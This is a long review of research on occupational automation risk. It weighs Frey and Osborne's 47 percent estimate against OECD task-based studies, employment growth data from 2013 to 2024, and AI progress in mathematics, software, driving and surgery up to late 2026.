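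Coelli and Borland's simple logistic model, shown in the table, puts 54 percent of American workers at high risk, so Frey and Osborne's more elaborate classifier can't be what makes their number so high. Nedelkoska and Quintini fitted the same kind of model to the same 70 labels and got 10 percent. The main difference is that Coelli and Borland used O*NET's ratings of occupations, while Nedelkoska and Quintini used workers' own answers in PIAAC. The gap could reflect real variation between workers, survey questions that measure the bottlenecks badly, or both.

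### Why Frey and Osborne's scores cluster

Osborne and Frey say the scores cluster because their model classifies most occupations with confidence, and they think its success in predicting hidden labels justifies that confidence. Coelli and Borland say the clustering is an artefact of fitting a logistic model to labels split almost evenly between ones and zeros.

Neither account is quite right. Nedelkoska and Quintini also used a logistic model with those labels, but their scores bunch in the middle, so the type of model alone can't explain the clustering. A logistic model gives extreme probabilities when its variables separate the cases labelled one from those labelled zero well, and probabilities close to the overall share of ones when they don't.

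Frey and Osborne made the separation easier by labelling only the clearest cases. Having few labels can also produce false certainty, because a model with many terms can fit them almost perfectly and then give extreme scores to occupations that nobody labelled. Coelli and Borland's extended model has about twenty terms for 70 labelled occupations, and it puts 51 percent of workers in occupations that score above 0.9. Coelli and Borland are right not to treat the clusters as two distinct kinds of work, but they attribute the clusters to the wrong part of the method.

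Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, tested how much the model matters. They asked 35 Austrian experts from machine learning and business about 100 common occupations. The experts judged whether technology would replace the typical tasks of each occupation "to a significant degree" within ten years. Stephany and Lorenz then related these opinions to the survey answers of individual workers in PIAAC, using two models:

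- A logistic model used only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and coded each as 1 or 0.
- A fractional model, similar to the one in the 2016 OECD paper, used the share of experts who had answered yes.

The logistic model produced scores near both ends of the scale and a large high-risk group, while the fractional model produced a single peak in the middle and a small high-risk group. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two. Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the choice of model explains most of the disagreement between earlier studies, and that variation between workers explains much less.

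Stephany and Lorenz's result is a problem for Arntz and colleagues because both models used individual workers' answers, so allowing for differences between workers doesn't by itself produce a low figure. But Stephany and Lorenz changed more than the type of model. The logistic model was trained without disputed occupations, such as accountants, which 63 percent of the experts judged automatable, and shop assistants, with 42 percent. The fractional model included them, which pulled its scores towards the middle. Coding the labels as 1 or 0 doesn't guarantee a large high-risk group either, since Nedelkoska and Quintini coded them that way and put only 14 percent at high risk.

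### Truck drivers, tractors and a taxi driver with a PhD

Osborne and Frey also used their 2018 article to reply to the two OECD papers. They accepted that work varies within occupations but thought the variation was minor. They argued that a cashier or taxi driver does essentially the same job everywhere, and that all truck drivers would be exposed when autonomous vehicles arrived. They complained that the OECD had published no evidence to the contrary and asked for the distribution of exposed workers by occupation.

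This is plausible for drivers and cashiers, but less so for managers, whose work depends more on where they are employed. But Osborne and Frey give no data of their own and don't mention the 38 percent calculation, which appeared the year before. The Mannheim institute where Arntz and colleagues did their research now offers US estimates by occupation for download, which meets part of the request.

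In 2019, Arntz and colleagues again cited Spitz-Oener's finding that occupations change mostly from within. Less than 1 percent of the decline in routine cognitive tasks in Germany between 1979 and 1999 occurred because occupations that relied on them shrank. This is good evidence that occupations adapt, but it doesn't show that workers in an occupation differ much at any one time. An occupation can change a great deal while its workers remain alike, as when every secretary swaps a typewriter for a computer.

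Frey and Osborne argue, second, that firms will simplify work to suit the machine even where tasks vary. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. This is their best point against the task-based approach, because PIAAC describes jobs as they are, not as an employer might redesign them.

However, redesign doesn't always remove the worker. Arntz and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over some of bank tellers' work. The number of tellers still rose, and their remaining tasks, such as dealing with small business customers, became more valuable.

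In their reply, Osborne and Frey also criticize the 2016 paper's use of personal characteristics. They point out that under its model, a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They are right that a machine's ability to drive the taxi doesn't depend on who is driving it now. A degree might indicate skilled tasks that the survey misses, but that is a weak defence when two people drive the same taxi.

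The mistake seems to have little effect on the total, though. For the United States, the figures are 10 percent without personal characteristics and 9 percent with them. Osborne and Frey suggest that Nedelkoska and Quintini got a higher figure, 14 percent rather than 9, because they left these characteristics out, but the two figures cover different sets of countries.

Finally, Osborne and Frey argue that the fairest way to choose between the models is by how well each predicts labels it hasn't been given. They say theirs is substantially more accurate than the OECD's on the AUC, the only measure available for both, but they give no figure for the OECD model.

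Even a large difference in AUC wouldn't settle the argument, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one model gives two automatable occupations 0.95 and 0.90 and two non-automatable ones 0.10 and 0.05, while another gives the same four 0.60, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.40. Both models have a perfect AUC of 1, but the first puts half the occupations at high risk and the second puts none there. A better AUC is a reason to trust Frey and Osborne's ranking over the OECD's, but not their 47 percent. Their 2013 paper also used the log likelihood, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Their classifier did best on that too, but they compared it only with their own alternatives.

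### Whole occupations and single jobs

Some of the gap remains because the two approaches assess different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over a whole occupation, with some simplification of the work. The OECD papers were meant to assess whether machines could do one worker's job as it stands. For example, a cashier might also train new staff. Even if no machine could do everything she does, a supermarket might be able to replace all its cashiers with machines and have a manager do the training, so a high score for the occupation and a low score for her job could both be right.

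Arntz and colleagues write in their 2019 chapter that Frey and Osborne's score is, strictly speaking, the estimated probability that the workshop experts would have labelled the occupation automatable. Neither approach measures the share of tasks that machines could do, although Pouliakas describes the 9 to 14 percent as jobs in which at least 70 percent of the tasks are automatable.

Dengler and Matthes did measure shares of tasks, and Arntz and colleagues cite the resulting estimate of 15 percent for Germany in support of their own figure. Dengler and Matthes classified 8,000 tasks from a German database as automatable or not, then calculated the automatable share for each of 4,000 occupations. Like Frey and Osborne, they scored occupations, but they still got a low number. Arntz and colleagues suggest that such narrow occupations come close to describing individual jobs. The low number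 may also reflect what Dengler and Matthes counted. Experts who expect employers to reorganise the work can give an occupation a 1 even if machines can't do many of its tasks.

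## How has the ranking held up against employment and against AI since 2013?

A job can survive after a machine becomes able to do it. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne note that firms have little reason to buy labour-saving machines while workers are cheap. In the eighteenth century, cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of machinery. Resistance can also stop a technology that works. In 2011 the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors opposed it.

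Arntz and colleagues make a similar point about slow adoption and add two more reasons. Workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs, and new technology creates work, because people have to make the machines and because the machines help firms sell more. Suppose a new machine lets six workers make the 1,000 chairs a month that used to take ten. If lower prices double sales, the firm needs twelve workers.

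Employment data are therefore only an indirect test of the ranking, and they can't confirm or refute the 47 percent estimate. But if technology has much influence on which occupations grow, and Frey and Osborne ranked them well, occupations with high scores should on average have grown more slowly than the rest.

### American employment, 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with the change in employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving large occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent. If the scores had no connection with growth, a gap that size would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time.

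The full scores predict employment growth better than the high-risk label does. On average, an occupation with a score of 0 grew by 13 percent and one with a score of 1 by about 6 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Still, the scores account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

Coelli and Borland then added to their regression the older division of work into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. Routine cognitive occupations, meaning office and sales work, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. With these groups included, the difference in growth between occupations scored 0 and 1 shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The scores and the older categories overlap heavily. On Frey and Osborne's scores, 81 percent of routine cognitive employment is high-risk,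 compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment.

Coelli and Borland conclude that the scores add nothing to the older theory in forecasting employment. That is a fair reading of the five years, but the estimate has a standard error of 2.85 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the original 6.6 points. The period also ended before language models came into wide use, and Frey and Osborne had claimed to improve on the older theory specifically for technology that goes beyond routine work.

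A single large occupation can also change the result. Personal care aides score 0.74, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million, which adds over a percentage point to the growth of the high-risk group.

ITIF, a think tank critical of the 47 percent estimate, published a cruder comparison in *Oops* (2022), which runs to the end of 2021. It reports a correlation of only 0.26 between automation risk and job loss. Recreational therapists, who have the lowest risk score, lost 8.9 percent of their jobs, while insurance underwriters, who have one of the highest, gained 16.4 percent. ITIF also misreads the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses.

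### Other countries

In a follow-up for the OECD, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) tested Nedelkoska and Quintini's task-based estimates. They sorted workers in 21 countries into 38 occupational groups and compared each group's risk in 2012 with its employment growth up to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half. Six groups shrank, all of them high-risk, and a category of clerical workers shrank most, by 13.5 percent.

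This gap is much wider than the one in the American data, but the two aren't directly comparable. The OECD figures are simple averages, so a small group counts as much as a large one, and the comparison doesn't control for routine work. There are also large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half their jobs above the cut-off, but were among the fastest-growing groups.

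Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth than other countries. They tended to have faster productivity growth, which fits the chair example, although countries also differ in many other ways.

*The time-less threat of automation* (2024), an Australian study, gives the ranking less support. It matched Frey and Osborne's scores to 335 occupations in the 2011, 2016 and 2021 censuses and found no statistically significant link between those scores and employment change in any of the five sectors examined. Nedelkoska and Quintini's high-risk measure was linked to employment change only in finance and insurance.

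### American employment, 2019 to 2024

The newest comparison is *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 US occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
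| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Models | 0.98 | +131% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | +9% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | +4% |

Broady and colleagues' averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. If the occupation "models" were left out, the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as the medium-risk average. The 70 occupations are also an odd selection, because they come from a list of the occupations where Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most and least applicable. The period includes the pandemic, which hit some occupations far harder than others.

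Across these studies, occupations with high scores tended to have slower job growth, but the link is weak and may largely reflect the long decline of routine office work. All the data also end before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, which more directly test what Frey and Osborne set out to judge.

### Mathematicians, programmers and writers

Frey and Osborne scored mathematicians at 0.047, application software developers at 0.042 and writers at 0.038, which put all three among the safest fifth of occupations. They attributed the mathematicians' low score to the creative intelligence the work requires, citing tasks such as "developing new principles and new relationships between existing mathematical principles".

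AI now does some of this work at the highest level. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions. Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts accepted the proof. In November AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

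Frey and Osborne's point about the difficulty of programming human values hardly applies to mathematical proofs, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Their originality variable didn't distinguish between new ideas that a machine can check and those that only people can judge. Mathematicians still choose which questions are worth asking, and that work looks more like the creativity Frey and Osborne had in mind.

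Software can also be tested automatically, at least in part. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Frey and Osborne gave computer and information research scientists a score of 0.015. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

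These figures show that developers' central task was far more automatable than a score of 0.042 suggests, but not that the whole occupation is automatable, since people at Anthropic still decide what to build and check the result. Frey and Osborne separated developers from computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design and scored 0.48. That distinction has held up. The economist Gad Levanon reports in a 2026 analysis of US payroll data that programmers' employment shrank between 2023 and 2025 while developers' grew by about 2 percent a year. He notes, however, that employers have long been relabelling programmers as developers.

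The evidence is more mixed for writers, because no computer can check whether a novel is good. Broady and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) in which people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. That counts against Frey and Osborne's view that machines would struggle to produce what people value, but a joke is a much smaller piece of work than a book.

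### Trucks and operating theatres

Progress on the perception and manipulation bottleneck has been slower. Broady and colleagues report that Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, can now recover after dropping an object, using one AI model for both walking and grasping. Such a demonstration is still far from reliable work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Heavy truck drivers scored 0.79, far above mathematicians. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, though it soon put an observer there at the truck maker's request. The runs show that a machine can handle a long stretch of motorway, the most regular part of the job, but drivers also load, inspect and repair trucks and find their way around unfamiliar yards.

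Surgeons were near the bottom of the ranking, at 0.0042. Most surgical robots in hospitals are instruments that a surgeon controls, but in *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere described a robot that, without human help, clipped and cut the duct and artery in eight gallbladders taken from pigs. The test covered one stage of one operation and carried no risk of a patient bleeding to death, so the low score still looks reasonable.

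Social intelligence is harder to judge. In a 2025 study by Schlegel and colleagues, described by Broady and colleagues, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. The tests measure whether someone can pick the best response to an emotional situation, but a nurse or a negotiator also has to win people's trust in person.

AI's progress has been close to the reverse of what the ranking implies. It has advanced furthest in some of the work done by highly educated people, which Frey and Osborne thought safest from automation, and less far in driving, which they thought much easier to automate.

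### From tasks to whole projects

Most paid work involves combining many steps into something a client will accept. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

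That is a sixteenfold rise, and a project is a better guide to automatability than a single task. But a project is still much smaller than an occupation. In these projects the client has already decided what they want and supplied the materials, while a freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they need when they aren't sure, and answer for mistakes. An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects therefore can't replace 41 percent of freelancers, and someone has to identify the 59 percent of projects it fails. The index also leaves out all work that requires physical presence, including truck driving and surgery.

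### What Frey and Osborne revised

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Frey and Osborne reconsidered their bottlenecks to automation after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They conceded that AI could now handle many social tasks that don't require meeting in person, and proposed that if a task can be done remotely, it can potentially be automated. They still expected people to keep work that depends on trust and long relationships. Amazon, for example, gives its biggest suppliers a human account manager and uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

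Frey and Osborne also accepted that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas, but not work that makes a conceptual leap. It might write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's 1957 film *The Seventh Seal*. Their view of physical work changed little, because a mistake in traffic can kill someone, unlike a false reference in an essay, which can be corrected.

Frey and Osborne expected AI to increase competition between workers in the near future rather than replace them on a mass scale. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city well drive for Uber. Frey's earlier research had found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. AI might likewise help average writers and designers undercut better ones.

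Frey and Osborne's rule about remote work has held up, as the Remote Labor Index suggests, but their view of what larger models could achieve has not. They thought that the limit of language models "may not be too far from current models", and that scaling alone was unlikely to widen the scope of automation much. Within three years AI was proving theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Frey and Osborne had made their forecast conditional on no major breakthroughs, but they didn't say what would count as one, so it is hard to tell whether they misjudged the bottlenecks or whether such a breakthrough occurred.

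Frey has since turned to AI's economic effects. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that the gains will disappoint even though the technology is powerful, because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. This could be true even if AI can automate a wide range of work.

### Measuring exposure task by task

Newer studies usually start from tasks and build up to occupations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an early example by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018). They had people rate 2,069 work activities on 23 factors, such as whether the necessary data exist and how serious a mistake would be. They then linked the activities to 18,939 tasks and averaged the task scores for each occupation, giving important tasks more weight.

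Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) scored occupations by matching 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 to the work activities in O*NET, according to Broady and colleagues. An occupation scores highly if people use Copilot for many of its activities, Copilot usually succeeds, and it can do a large part of each activity. Interpreters score 0.49, mathematicians 0.39 and dishwashers 0.02. A high score indicates that AI is useful in the occupation, but not whether it helps workers or replaces them.

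In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used language models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 steps smaller than tasks. A plumber's visit, for example, includes arranging the appointment, which a language model can do, and cutting out a burst pipe, which it can't. On their index, planning and design is the most exposed work and physical work with tools is the least. Frey and Osborne's scores put these in the opposite order. Across 618 occupations, those that consist more of language tend to have lower 2013 scores, with a correlation of −0.40.

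Gao and Huang acknowledge that part of this reversal comes from what each study counts as automation. Frey and Osborne included robots, but a score based on Copilot conversations cannot account for them. Physical work may therefore look safer on some of the newer measures than it is.

The newer scores have not predicted employment well so far. Levanon tested two widely used ones against industry-adjusted employment growth from 2023 to 2025 in 29 groups of white-collar occupations. If exposure to AI led to job losses, the correlation with growth should be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and +0.05 for one by Eloundou and colleagues. Clerical work shrank, while management, engineering and science grew. Employment of customer service representatives, for instance, grew 3.2 percent a year faster than the average job in 2015–19, but later grew 4.2 percent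 a year slower than average.

Levanon didn't test Frey and Osborne's scores, but this pattern fits those scores better than it fits the newer indices, because Frey and Osborne rated most office support jobs as high risk and most management jobs as low risk. The older theory of routine work would have predicted much the same pattern. Levanon thinks the difference depends on how far an employer can specify and check a job's output, which would explain why translators are losing work even though translation isn't routine.

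It is also unclear how much of the clerical decline is due to AI. Companies had hired heavily after the pandemic and were cutting back in the same years. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to language models began to rise before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.
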